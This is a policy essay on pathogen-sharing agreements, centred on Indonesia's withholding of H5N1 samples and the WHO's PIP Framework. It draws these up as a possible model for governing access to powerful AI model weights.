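# Pathogen-sharing agreements as a model for sharing or restricting dangerous AI models

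## Virus samples, genetic sequences and model weights

Pathogen-sharing agreements set the terms on which countries supply dangerous viruses and other microbes, or their genetic sequences, to laboratories and companies abroad. Most also require users to provide something in return, such as vaccines, money or training. Governments have argued over these terms since the end of 2006, when Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO). Other rules bar the general sharing of a small number of pathogens.

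A related dispute has begun over artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in a few countries build the most capable AI models, and the same model can help a hospital defend its computer network or help a criminal break into it. In June 2026 the United States government used export controls to make Anthropic, an American developer, withdraw two of its models for almost three weeks. Some of the lessons from two decades of bargaining over viruses may apply to an international arrangement for sharing or restricting dangerous models.

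### From a patient to a vaccine

Influenza viruses evolve as they circulate, so a vaccine that matched last year's strains may not match this year's. No country can track these changes alone, because the strain it faces next winter may now be spreading on another continent. In 1957, laboratories working with the WHO detected an unknown influenza virus in Singapore, which went on to cause a pandemic that killed more than a million people. They offered other laboratories materials to test for the virus and start developing a vaccine.

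According to WHO's *70 years of GISRS* (2022), countries send viruses abroad so that laboratories can judge whether a new strain could cause a pandemic, prepare vaccines, keep test kits up to date, and check whether antiviral drugs still work. The laboratories work through the WHO influenza network, which dates from 1952 and was renamed from GISN to GISRS in 2011. In 2022 it had 148 national influenza centres in 124 countries.

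A clinic takes a specimen from a patient with a flu-like illness or a severe respiratory infection and sends it to the national centre. Under WHO's *Operational Guidance on Sharing Seasonal Influenza viruses*, the centre tests the specimen for influenza and tries to grow the virus. It then selects a small share of what it finds to send abroad. *Operational guidance for sharing seasonal influenza viruses with WHO Collaborating Centres*, a summary from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, recommends sending samples from the last four to eight weeks. Priority goes to viruses the centre cannot identify and to samples from clinically significant cases and unusual outbreaks. The network tested about 3.4 million specimens a year between 2014 and 2019, but as of 2022 only about 20,000 virus samples a year went on to the next stage.

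That next stage is a WHO collaborating centre, one of seven that the WHO now lists. Its staff sequence the virus's genes and measure how well antibodies against older strains still recognise it. Twice a year, once for each hemisphere, experts compare the results and recommend strains for the coming season's vaccines. The collaborating centres turn the chosen strains into candidate vaccine viruses, which grow well enough for mass production. Manufacturers receive these free of charge (PAHO, 2025). Four other laboratories supply the reagents that manufacturers use to check the strength of each batch.

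For half a century, countries shared viruses through this system out of scientific habit. No treaty required them to do so or required manufacturers to give them anything in return. In *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (2008), the legal scholar David Fidler describes the resulting complaint that poorer countries supplied samples and information, while companies in rich countries got the samples free and patented products that the suppliers could not afford.

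### Who has rights over a virus

The countries that made this complaint found a legal argument in the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 conservation treaty that had 196 parties by 2022. The treaty grew partly out of anger at what critics called biopiracy. Firms from industrialised countries were collecting plants and other organisms in the developing world and making profitable products from them, while the people who had tended these resources got nothing.

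The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 15. Access to Genetic Resources* gives national governments the authority to decide who gets access to genetic resources, because states have sovereign rights over their natural resources. A user needs the country's prior informed consent, meaning permission before taking the material, unless the country has waived that requirement. The user and provider must also reach mutually agreed terms, which in practice means a contract that covers how they will share research results and any commercial gains. This arrangement is called access and benefit sharing. Governments' power to refuse access is limited, because the article also requires them to try to make access easier for environmentally sound uses.

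Benefits need not be cash. *What are the options?* (Rizk, Strobeyko and colleagues, 2022), a discussion paper from the Geneva Graduate Institute, lists co-authorship of papers, royalties on products, access to vaccines in an outbreak and help with building laboratories.

Whether the treaty applies to viruses is disputed, but its wording favours those who think it does. The treaty text on InforMEA, a portal for environmental treaties, defines genetic material as anything "of plant, animal, microbial or other origin containing functional units of heredity", and a genetic resource as genetic material of actual or potential value. An influenza virus seems to fit both definitions, since it has genes and is valuable to vaccine makers.

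Fidler objects that the Convention is meant to protect things people have conserved and cultivated, whereas bird flu spread into Indonesia from elsewhere and governments want to eradicate it. He argues that the virus's value to humanity comes from sharing it widely for surveillance and vaccines, and that a national right to withhold it can only obstruct this. He adds that the treaty's own members had discussed avian influenza only as a threat to biodiversity.

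This is a persuasive reading of what the drafters intended, but it has not settled the matter. Rizk and colleagues report that many parties to the Convention, including the European Union, treat pathogens as covered by it. The pharmaceutical industry has argued that they are not, but Rizk and colleagues think those governments are unlikely to change their position. A laboratory that wants a foreign virus may therefore need a permit and a contract.

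Negotiating a separate contract for every virus suits neither side well. In *When science meets sovereignty* (2026), Adam Strobeyko describes how the two sides' incentives can conflict. A government may hesitate to share a virus if it won't be able to buy the resulting vaccine. A company that dislikes one country's conditions may look for comparable material in a country that asks for less. Much of the later negotiation over pathogens has been about finding standard terms that would make this case-by-case bargaining unnecessary.

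### How a sequence differs from a sample

A virus sample is a physical object that somebody has to store and ship, and it can run out. Of the 17 countries that reported human cases of animal influenza to the WHO in 2020 and 2021, 15 shared viruses with the network; the other two had no material left to share. Because a sample passes from one known laboratory to another, a contract can cover each transfer.

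Genetic sequence data, which biodiversity negotiators call "digital sequence information", are the same organism's genetic code recorded as text. Once a laboratory has put the sequence in a database, anyone with access can copy it at almost no cost, and the original holder still has it. The main advantage of sharing sequences is speed. GISAID, a database that opened in 2008 for influenza sequences, made the first complete genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 available within 48 hours of its completion. Laboratories elsewhere could start work without waiting for a physical sample.

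For many tasks, laboratories can now use a virus's genetic sequence instead of a sample, though they still need some virus to see how antibodies react to it. Companies sell synthetic DNA made to order, and a skilled laboratory can rebuild some viruses from their published sequences. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that synthetic DNA is probably the easiest route to a modified pathogen and that a malicious actor using it would not need infectious source material. They also describe an experiment in which researchers used an AI model trained on biological data to generate, from scratch, a substantially modified virus that infects only bacteria.

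A country that hopes to trade its virus samples for vaccines loses bargaining power when a company can work from the genetic sequence instead. Strobeyko writes of genetic resources "dematerializing" in ways that could undermine existing promises to share benefits. Biosecurity is also harder, because locking up samples no longer stops malicious people from obtaining a virus that can be made from its sequence. Some of the burden of prevention therefore shifts to the firms that make DNA and can screen their orders.

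Rizk and colleagues found in 2022 that governments had still not negotiated any formal international rules specifically for sequence data, leaving the matter to scientific custom and the databases' own policies. Since then, a growing number of states have used their national laws to claim control over sequences.

### Model weights and how people get access to them

The AI models at issue here are very large files of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Running the finished model costs far less, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run or alter it.

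Developers choose how much access to a model they give. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. Users send requests and get replies through a chat application or an interface that other software can call. Some developers also let customers adjust a hosted model with their own data, which is called fine-tuning. In all these arrangements, the host can log what people do, limit it, or close an account. A narrower form is trusted-partner access, in which the developer opens a restricted model only to organisations it has vetted.

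An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights don't release the training data or training code, so outsiders can use the model but not reproduce it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag the best hosted models by only several months.

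Publishing weights is irreversible. Deleting them from a website stops casual users but does not remove the copies on other people's machines. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by two Chinese organisations, Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, adds that after release the developer cannot see abuse, trace it to a source or make anyone install a correction.

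The built-in safeguards are weaker too. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a person who holds the weights can undo that training with some fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and skill to run and modify that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. This somewhat eases the concern about amateurs, but not about hostile states or rich criminal groups.

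Weights can also spread without anyone deciding to publish them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights, but they judged that data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

### What makes a model dangerous

Cyberattack is one of the two abilities that dominate the debate. A model with this ability can find flaws in software and use them to break into systems. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off had compromised its hardest simulated network, without human help, in every completed run. Defenders need much the same skills, since they have to find flaws before they can repair them.

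The other ability is helping people build biological weapons. Models can explain laboratory procedures and work out why an experiment failed, which people used to learn mostly by working in a lab. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

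It is harder to establish how much a model adds to the real danger. An attacker still needs equipment and regulated materials, and has to carry out difficult procedures by hand. Researchers cannot lawfully test the whole process, so they compare how well people do harmless stand-in tasks with and without AI. Early studies found little or no effect, though they were small and used models that are now outdated. A later study found that a model without safeguards gave substantial help compared with the internet alone.

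### Two aims in one arrangement

Any system for governing virus samples, genetic sequences or model weights has to spread their benefits and prevent their misuse. A rule that serves one aim can easily make the other harder to achieve.

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes the risks of making access to AI models too loose or too tight. If access is too loose, models without safeguards spread around the world and nobody can retract them. If it is too tight, safety researchers cannot do their work, speakers of smaller languages cannot adapt models to their needs, and a few companies and governments end up with most of the power. Tse and colleagues list "benefit-sharing", a term from the pathogen negotiations, among the reasons for releasing weights. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that the right answer may vary by model,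 because releasing some models' weights could enable acute misuse, while withholding others could hold back science or concentrate power.

Biologists also have to decide what to share and what to restrict. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues that biological data should normally be open, because openness speeds up discovery and lets others check results. It proposes restricting access to the narrow subset of new data that could teach an AI model to design more dangerous pathogens.

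This shared problem is the main reason for the comparison. Governments have tried several ways to handle it for viruses, including contracts, levies, closed lists and export licences, and some of these have run long enough to show results. They have barely started to address it for AI models, and Kembery and colleagues saw no international consensus on who should have access to what. They feared that countries would set separate rules that undercut one another, and wrote that a bad decision about access in any one country "creates risks everywhere".

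## Indonesia's refusal to share H5N1 samples

Indonesia found its first human cases of H5N1 bird flu in July 2005. By 16 February 2007 the WHO had counted 81 cases there, 63 of them fatal. Only Vietnam had more cases, and no country had more deaths (Fidler, *Indonesia's Decision to Withhold Influenza Virus Samples from the World Health Organization*, 2007). Health officials feared that the virus, which circulated mainly in poultry, would mutate and start to spread easily between people. In May 2006 eight blood relatives in Indonesia fell ill with confirmed or probable H5N1 and seven died, which raised fears that a pandemic was beginning.

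Until then, Indonesia had sent its samples abroad free of charge and without a contract, as other countries did. It stopped within a year, and governments took more than four years to settle the dispute that followed.

### The grievances

Health Minister Siti Fadilah Supari and three Indonesian colleagues gave their government's version of events in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008). CIDRAP News, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, summarized the paper in *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008). The paper's main charge is that WHO laboratories broke the WHO's own rules. Under guidance the WHO issued in March 2005, its reference laboratories would ask the country of origin before publishing results or passing a virus outside the network. But from April 2006, scientists presented analyses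 of Indonesian viruses at international meetings without asking or telling Indonesia. Others offered Indonesian experts co-authorship when the manuscript was almost finished.

The family cluster of May 2006 worsened relations. Critics accused Indonesia of sharing its genetic data with only a small circle of researchers, and the government responded by putting all its H5N1 sequences in GenBank, a public database. It also stopped sending samples abroad to confirm cases, but still sent them to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for risk assessment and vaccine work.

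In 2006 Supari also tried to build an Indonesian stockpile of Tamiflu, an antiviral drug that the WHO was urging countries to store. But richer countries with no human cases had already bought up the supply, according to Kamradt-Scott and Lee (2011), in *The 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*.

Late in 2006, a journalist confirmed to Indonesian officials that an Australian company, CSL, planned to make a vaccine from a virus Indonesia had given the WHO. CSL announced the vaccine in January 2007, according to Reuters' *Indonesia ban risks WHO flu protection system* (2007). Supari and her co-authors treat this as the turning point. The US government had already publicly ordered work on a vaccine from an Indonesian strain in March 2006, a decision its spokesman called routine in CIDRAP News' *HHS using Indonesian strain for second H5N1 flu vaccine* (2006). Foreign laboratories and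 companies saw nothing unusual in using shared viruses this way, which helps explain why nobody had asked Indonesia for permission.

Patents added to the anger. The WHO acknowledged that applicants had sought patents on modified versions of shared H5N1 viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Edward Hammond, writing for GRAIN, a campaign group that sided with Indonesia, counted international patent applications for influenza vaccines whose claims mentioned H5N1: one from before 2006, five from 2006, eleven from 2007 and seven from the first part of 2008. Two laboratories in the WHO's network, the CDC and St Jude's Children's Research Hospital, had filed claims on shared viruses. Most of the applications he counted came after Indonesia had stopped sharing, so patents probably did more to prolong the dispute than to start it.

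### The halt and the false restarts

Indonesia stopped sharing samples in December 2006, according to CIDRAP News and to Kamradt-Scott and Lee, while Supari and her co-authors date the decision to January 2007. The international press reported it in early February. At about the same time, Indonesia signed a memorandum with Baxter International, an American vaccine maker, as a basis for later supply agreements. Baxter said the memorandum would not stop Indonesia from sharing viruses with others, but the timing made flu researchers suspicious.

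On 16 February Supari and David Heymann, the WHO's head of communicable diseases, issued a joint statement. CIDRAP News' *Indonesia to resume sharing H5N1 samples with WHO* (2007) reported that Indonesia accepted that "responsible, free, and rapid sharing" of influenza viruses was necessary for global health security and agreed to resume it. The WHO backed Indonesia's talks with vaccine companies and promised to work on ways of distributing pandemic vaccines fairly. Heymann hoped for samples within a week or two, but Supari said sharing would begin once the new vaccine arrangements were in place.

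A week later Indonesia had still sent no samples, according to a US embassy report in Scoop's *Cablegate*, a collection of leaked diplomatic cables. In another cable published by Scoop, the WHO's representative in Jakarta described a telephone call between Supari and Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general. Supari would resume sharing as soon as the WHO assured her in writing that it would use the samples only to assess risk and not for commerce. This condition was central to the dispute because the WHO's network had always used the same samples for both purposes.

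After further talks in Jakarta in March, Indonesia again announced that it would share samples. In May it said it was sending three. Heymann told reporters that August that laboratories had detected the virus's genetic material in them but found no live virus (CIDRAP News, *WHO: Indonesia's withholding of viruses endangers world*, 2007). He said Indonesia was by then the only country not sharing samples from its human cases. In September it sent samples from two people who had died in Bali. *Indonesia, H5N1, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Irwin, 2010) reports that Indonesia shared no samples in 2009, not even of the swine flu virus that caused that year's pandemic.

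### The resolution of May 2007

The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member countries, took up the matter in May 2007. Indonesia and more than 20 other developing countries proposed a draft resolution that would have required the supplying country's prior informed consent for passing its virus, or parts of it, outside the WHO's centres. Manufacturers worried that the requirement would slow vaccine production, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Health assembly tackles proposals on avian flu virus sharing* (2007).

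The fullest account of the bargaining is Shashikant's *WHA avian flu decision links sharing of virus and benefits*, from the Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to Indonesia. Diplomats told Shashikant that the United States refused any wording that gave supplying countries "ownership" of viruses or "rights" over them. The United States also objected to "prior informed consent", which led to a deadlock, and the Thai chairman reportedly threatened to resign.

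On 23 May the assembly adopted a compromise, resolution WHA60.28. Its preamble recognises "the sovereign right of States over their biological resources", a phrase taken from the Convention on Biological Diversity, which the United States has never joined. The resolution did not include the general consent rule that Indonesia wanted. During an international health emergency, all influenza vaccine makers were to have full access to the pandemic vaccine viruses that WHO centres develop. Anyone who wanted a virus for a purpose outside the network's normal work would have to ask the laboratory that had supplied it.

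The assembly also tasked Chan with setting up an international vaccine stockpile, writing guidelines for distributing pandemic vaccine fairly and at affordable prices, and commissioning a report on patents. A working group would draft standard terms for sharing viruses. But the members had left the most difficult phrases undefined, including "timely sharing" and fair distribution, as CIDRAP News' *WHO has draft agreement virus sharing dispute* (2007) noted of the draft. The resolution was also not binding. Heymann said, "If countries wish to make exceptions, they will make exceptions," according to a CIDRAP News (2007) report on the day of the vote.

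Officials from 23 countries met in Singapore that summer but still did not settle the terms for sharing samples. They discussed, among other ideas, having the WHO itself own the viruses. In Geneva in November, governments acknowledged that trust in the network had broken down and asked the WHO to build a system for tracking samples. Indonesia now insisted that a standard material transfer agreement accompany every sample it sent abroad. This contract would allow diagnostic use but require Indonesia's permission for any commercial use. The United States objected that such benefit-sharing terms would weaken companies' incentive to develop vaccines.

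By mid-2008 the negotiators had narrowed the planned agreement to viruses with pandemic potential, leaving out seasonal influenza. A year later they still disagreed about patents and the scope of the contract, including whether it would bind a third party who received a virus from someone who had signed. They also had not decided what a country could do if a user broke the terms. Supari had told her staff that she preferred deadlock to compromise. Indonesia replaced her as minister in 2009, but the negotiators did not reach agreement until April 2011.

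### Whether Indonesia had a duty to share

The influenza network relied on habit, so Indonesia broke no treaty when it stopped sending samples. The 1969 version of the WHO's International Health Regulations, a treaty on the spread of disease between countries, did not cover influenza. A habit can become binding customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. Fidler found no sign that states had shared viruses for that reason.

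The United States and Chan relied on the revised Regulations, which the assembly had adopted in 2005 and which took effect on 15 June 2007. Article 6 requires countries to give the WHO "public health information" about events that might become international emergencies. Chan told delegates in May 2007 that countries which did not share avian influenza viruses would "fail" the Regulations. Indonesia answered that "information" means facts and does not include physical virus samples.

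In *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, Fidler sets out both readings. The broad reading, under which the duty to inform includes sharing virus samples, rests on the treaty's purpose of protecting people against the international spread of disease. Experts need a sample of a new influenza virus to assess it properly, so a duty to inform that excluded samples would make little sense. A 2006 assembly resolution supports this reading by urging members to send the WHO's centres "information and relevant biological materials" on dangerous influenza strains. The duty would cover only samples for assessing risk, so countries could still bargain over vaccines.

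The case for the narrow reading starts with the text. Article 6 lists what countries should report, such as laboratory results and numbers of deaths, and every item is information in the ordinary sense. Article 46 deals separately with "biological substances" and asks countries only to ease their transport. An earlier draft would have required countries to hand over "materials and samples" when they suspected a deliberate release, but the negotiators dropped that clause, knowing that some countries had failed to share samples of SARS and H5N1. Even the 2006 resolution lists information and materials separately.

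The narrow reading is stronger. Fidler concluded in February 2007 that withholding samples would not breach the new Regulations, though he left the question open in a later article. American officials did not state their claim consistently either. Their delegation in Geneva said that withholding viruses "will violate the legal obligations" under the Regulations, while Health Secretary Mike Leavitt called it "inconsistent with the spirit" of those obligations.

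Another argument concerned the months before the Regulations took effect. A country that has consented to a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it enters into force, and Indonesia had let the deadline for objections pass in December 2006. This argument still depends on the broad reading of the Regulations, because a country can hardly defeat a treaty's purpose by declining to do something the treaty would not have required.

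Indonesia also needed a legal basis for its claim to the benefits, so it turned to the Convention on Biological Diversity. Sovereignty alone could justify keeping samples at home, but it did not obviously give Indonesia a say over what a company in Melbourne did with a virus that had already left the country. The Convention's rules on consent and contracts might give it that say. The Regulations also preserve countries' rights under other treaties, though countries are supposed to interpret the two sets of rules as compatible.

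Fidler doubts that the Convention fits H5N1, a virus nobody wants to conserve. He also points to the preamble, which gives states rights over "their own biological resources", a phrase he thinks hardly describes a virus that "invaded" Indonesia. He adds that withholding samples could even work against the Convention's aims, because H5N1 kills wild birds and surveillance helps protect them.

Irwin points out that it can be hard to say which country owns an influenza virus. Migrating birds carry avian influenza across many borders, and a traveller infected with one strain could catch another abroad and produce a mixture of the two. If every country did own its viruses, neighbours with nearly identical strains could end up bidding against each other for a drug company's business. These are good reasons not to run influenza surveillance under biodiversity law, though Indonesia's supporters could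 fairly say that its case involved the same unequal exchange the Convention was written to correct.

### The argument over "viral sovereignty"

Supari's strongest argument was the shortage of vaccine. The WHO estimated in 2006 that the world's factories could make 350 million doses of ordinary three-strain flu vaccine a year. In an emergency they might produce 1.5 billion doses against a single strain, for a population of more than six billion. Most of this capacity was in nine industrialised countries, and several rich governments had signed contracts that gave them priority. Thailand's delegate told the WHO's executive board in January 2007 what this meant for countries that supplied viruses: "when the pandemic occurs, they survive and we die."

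In *Q&A*, an interview with Butler (2007), Supari said that shared samples became the property of laboratories in rich countries, which used them to produce papers, patents and vaccines. Indonesia would allow research on its viruses, but companies that wanted to make vaccines from them would have to negotiate with Indonesia. She also claimed that the system would lead some people to "create diseases" for profit, but offered no evidence.

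In April 2008 Leavitt accused Indonesia of holding out for royalties. Supari's adviser Widjaja Lukito denied it in the Taipei Times (2008) and said the aim was to make vaccines accessible to all developing countries, perhaps through an international trust that would buy in bulk or secure lower prices for poorer countries. But in February 2007 the head of the national health research institute had told the *Financial Times* that the government wanted to keep control of the intellectual property rights in the deadliest strain. Hammond insists that Indonesia never claimed intellectual property in any virus, though it may still have considered doing so. Hameiri argues in *Avian influenza, 'viral sovereignty', and the politics of health security in Indonesia* that Supari's appeal to sovereignty also served a political struggle at home.

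Heymann was the most prominent critic inside the WHO. In August 2007 he said Indonesia was putting "the public health security of the whole world at risk". He added that it was endangering its own people, because vaccines made without its current viruses might not match the strains infecting Indonesians. This second point is weaker if Indonesians could not have obtained the vaccine anyway, as Supari expected.

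The harshest attack came from the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke and the writer Laurie Garrett in Project Syndicate's *When "Sovereignty" Risks Global Health* (2008). They described Supari's position as "viral sovereignty", the idea that a deadly virus belongs to the country where it appears, and called it "dangerous and morally reprehensible". They wrote that since 2005 Indonesia had shared samples from only two of more than 135 infected people. This is hard to reconcile with Indonesia's account that it sent all its clinical specimens abroad until mid-2006 and some after that. The figure of two matches the Bali cases of September 2007, so it may describe only the period after the halt.

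Garrett had been more conciliatory a few months earlier. In *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, Garrett and Fidler (2007) called the refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous" but accepted that both sides had legitimate complaints. They proposed a stockpile in Hong Kong of more than 500 million vaccine doses, which the G8 countries and the larger Asian economies would guarantee to buy. Garrett and Fidler wanted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, a group of governments around the Pacific, to run the stockpile because they thought it had the political weight to persuade Indonesia to share new samples.

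### What the embargo cost and what it won

Indonesia's case count rose from 81 in mid-February 2007 to 116 at the end of the year. In those months the WHO's laboratories are known to have received the three samples without live virus and the material from Bali. For most of the time until 2011, foreign experts could not properly track H5N1 in Indonesia, where it had killed the most people, because they lacked the live virus needed to see whether it was becoming resistant to drugs or drifting away from the strains in experimental vaccines. Indonesia also tended to report human cases in batches rather than as they occurred.

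From 2008 Indonesia shared H5N1 genetic sequences through the GISAID database, whose users agree to consult whoever supplied a sequence before publishing or making intellectual property agreements. This partly made up for the missing samples, but scientists can predict only so much from a sequence about how a virus will evolve.

By luck, H5N1 did not cause a pandemic during the dispute, so the worst possible harm never occurred. If the virus had begun to spread between Indonesians in 2008, laboratories abroad might have taken weeks longer to recognise it and start developing a vaccine, and Indonesians would have been among the first to suffer.

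The gains from Indonesia's refusal are also hard to measure, because some were already planned. In 2007 six developing countries, including Indonesia, received $18 million in total towards making their own influenza vaccines. But the WHO had launched its plan to expand vaccine production in September 2006, before Indonesia stopped sharing samples. Three manufacturers pledged 210 million doses for an H5N1 stockpile, but the stockpile still did not physically exist in 2011.

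Indonesia's clearest achievement was to change what governments were willing to negotiate. Before 2007, they had treated virus sharing as a technical matter for laboratories. Afterwards they accepted that countries supplying viruses had to receive something in return, and they wrote this link into the PIP Framework in 2011. Hammond reports that after the November 2007 talks, Chan told delegates she had not previously understood what Indonesia and its allies meant by fair sharing of benefits.

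Kamradt-Scott and Lee call the 2011 agreement a diplomatic standoff rather than real reform, and argue that after four years of talks, poorer countries' access to vaccines had improved very little. They would have put the effort into building vaccine factories in those countries. They confirm that Indonesia resumed sharing once the talks had ended. In a recent feature, *From fragmented reporting to tested readiness in Indonesia*, WHO lists "global virus sharing" among the country's contributions to pandemic readiness.

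### Why the threat worked

Indonesia had H5N1 samples that others could not easily get elsewhere. *WHO changes H5N1 strains for pandemic vaccines, raising concern over virus evolution*, from CIDRAP News, reported that most human H5N1 infections since the start of 2006 had occurred in Indonesia, and that they came from a branch of the virus distinct from those found in China and in Europe and the Middle East. A US Navy laboratory in Jakarta had given the United States another route to Indonesian samples, but Indonesia closed it in 2008 after the two governments failed to agree on terms for transferring them.

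In 2016, Brazil's laws on access and benefit sharing delayed the export of Zika samples, and foreign researchers had to negotiate. The negotiations became redundant when the virus reached Puerto Rico, a US territory where the CDC could collect it, as *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* (2023) recounts.

Governments that feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, with its estimated 50 to 100 million deaths, could not simply wait for Indonesia to give in. H5N1 had spread from 17 countries at the end of 2005 to 60 by September 2007, and in some outbreaks it had killed up to 70% of the people known to have caught it.

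WHO and its other member states had no good way to compel Indonesia to share samples. Because Indonesia had never promised to share, it could stop without clearly breaking a rule. WHO officials discussed using the new International Health Regulations, but neither they nor the member states wanted to use a newly negotiated treaty for the first time to punish a member. Garrett and Fidler warned that frustrated countries might take the matter to the UN Security Council. Irwin thought this unlikely to succeed, partly because China, which has a veto there, was sensitive about outsiders using disease as a reason to interfere. Many developing countries supported Indonesia while continuing to send their own samples, so they could benefit from any concessions without being blamed for withholding samples.

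Indonesia could bargain only with viruses it had not yet shared. By 2006 the WHO was already offering an Indonesian strain to vaccine developers, and withholding new samples could not reverse that. Influenza keeps changing, so the network needed new samples, which gave a country with a continuing outbreak leverage. Hammond saw that this leverage was shrinking as companies learned to build influenza genes from published sequences.

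The 2009 swine flu pandemic killed fewer people than experts had first expected, and Kamradt-Scott and Lee describe donors in the following years as tired of the subject. By the time governments settled the terms in 2011, the alarm that had led them to negotiate had largely passed, which may be one reason the poorer countries did not get more.

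## The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework

On 24 May 2011 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, which settled the dispute over Indonesia's refusal to share H5N1 samples. Countries agreed to keep sending the WHO's laboratories any influenza virus that might cause a pandemic. Manufacturers that receive those viruses must promise vaccines or other help for the next pandemic, and those that use the WHO influenza network are to pay the WHO a yearly contribution.

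WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011) covers influenza viruses that have infected people and whose haemagglutinin, a protein on the virus's surface, differs from that of seasonal strains. Few people are likely to be immune to such a virus. The Framework does not cover seasonal influenza or any other pathogen.

### How countries supply viruses

A country should send material from every human case of such a virus, "as feasible", to a WHO collaborating centre or H5 reference laboratory of its choice. The material may be a patient's swab, a virus grown from it, or RNA extracted from the virus. The country may also supply the same material directly to a company or a foreign laboratory, as long as it supplies the WHO's laboratories as a priority.

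A country that sends a sample under the PIP Framework consents to its onward transfer, including to commercial users who have signed a contract with the WHO. The country decides once, when it ships the sample, and knows what kind of contract later users will have to sign. This got around the disagreement over prior informed consent that had deadlocked the 2007 talks. The Framework also recognises states' sovereign right over their biological resources, so Indonesia and its allies did not have to give up that principle.

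A standard material transfer agreement called SMTA1 governs transfers between laboratories inside the network. New laboratories agree to it by joining the network, and those that were already members in 2011 by accepting their new terms of reference, so nobody has to sign it. Several clauses address Indonesia's complaints about how foreign scientists had treated its samples. A laboratory that receives a virus must actively try to involve scientists from the laboratory that supplied it in the research and in writing the papers. It must also credit the country or laboratory that provided the material.

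The rule on intellectual property is looser. Neither the sender nor the receiver "should seek to obtain any intellectual property rights" on the materials, whereas the clause on scientific collaboration uses the stronger word "shall". Patents obtained before the Framework was adopted remain valid. The rule covers the viruses themselves, so it does not rule out patents on vaccines and production methods developed with them. The separate contract for companies contains no such rule.

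If two laboratories disagree, either can refer the dispute to the WHO's director-general, who may recommend a solution and must report it to the assembly. The director-general cannot impose a settlement under SMTA1, but the agreement envisages that the WHO may suspend a laboratory or revoke its membership of the network, which would be a serious penalty for an influenza centre.

An electronic system tracks the materials into, through and out of the network. Laboratories record each shipment, and the WHO asks its centres to send a summary of their findings to the laboratory that supplied the virus. A government should therefore no longer have to learn from a journalist that a foreign company is working with its virus. Materials that laboratories exchange purely for surveillance, diagnosis or quality control are exempt because they do not count as PIP materials. In a pandemic, the director-general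 may also relax the recording rules for the pandemic strain so that paperwork does not slow the response.

### What manufacturers promise

Anyone outside the network who wants the materials must sign a second contract, SMTA2, with the WHO. WHO's 2011 text requires a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs to accept at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it comes off the production line
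- reserve at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms, with affordable royalties
- grant royalty-free licences to those manufacturers or to the WHO

The 10% figure is a starting point for negotiation. A footnote allows anything from 5% to 20%, so a company might donate 5% and reserve another 5%. As the menu is worded, a company could also choose the two licensing options and supply no vaccine.

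Makers of test kits and other products choose one commitment from a separate menu, which includes donating kits and helping to strengthen laboratories in developing countries. Universities and research institutes that receive the materials must also sign a contract with the WHO, but the menus set minimum commitments only for manufacturers. Recipients may pass the materials only to others who have such a contract, except when the director-general allows a transfer while asking the new recipient to sign one. This rule settled the question of transfers to third parties, which still divided negotiators in 2009.

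A set-aside is a promise of a fixed share of future production. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* calls the result a "virtual vaccine stockpile", since the doses do not exist until a pandemic begins. The Framework also included plans for a physical stockpile of 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, with 50 million to help contain the first outbreaks and 100 million for developing countries once a pandemic began. The plans relied on manufacturers to donate the doses.

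Stored doses are available immediately, but they expire and may not match the strain that eventually spreads. A set-aside yields vaccine against the right strain, and the number of doses grows with the industry's capacity, but nobody receives any until factories have switched to pandemic production. Until then, it costs manufacturers little, which probably made it easier for them to accept. *Pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest* reports that governments used a set-aside again, at 20%, in the 2025 WHO Pandemic Agreement.

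### How a non-binding resolution creates binding contracts

The PIP Framework is a World Health Assembly resolution that governments do not have to obey. Most of its clauses about benefits ask governments to "urge" manufacturers to set aside vaccine, charge poorer countries less or share technology. Steven Solomon, a WHO lawyer, told a 2018 workshop that the document as a whole has no legal force but that some parts do, including the contracts with vaccine makers (National Academies, *Exploring Lessons Learned from a Century of Outbreaks*, 2019).

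Those contracts bind companies because the companies consent to them, so no parliament has to ratify them. Under the resolution, the director-general is to make agreements with outside users, and laboratories in the network may release the materials only to users who have one. A manufacturer that wants a candidate vaccine virus must therefore sign a binding contract with the WHO. If the two cannot settle a dispute by negotiation, they must go to arbitration.

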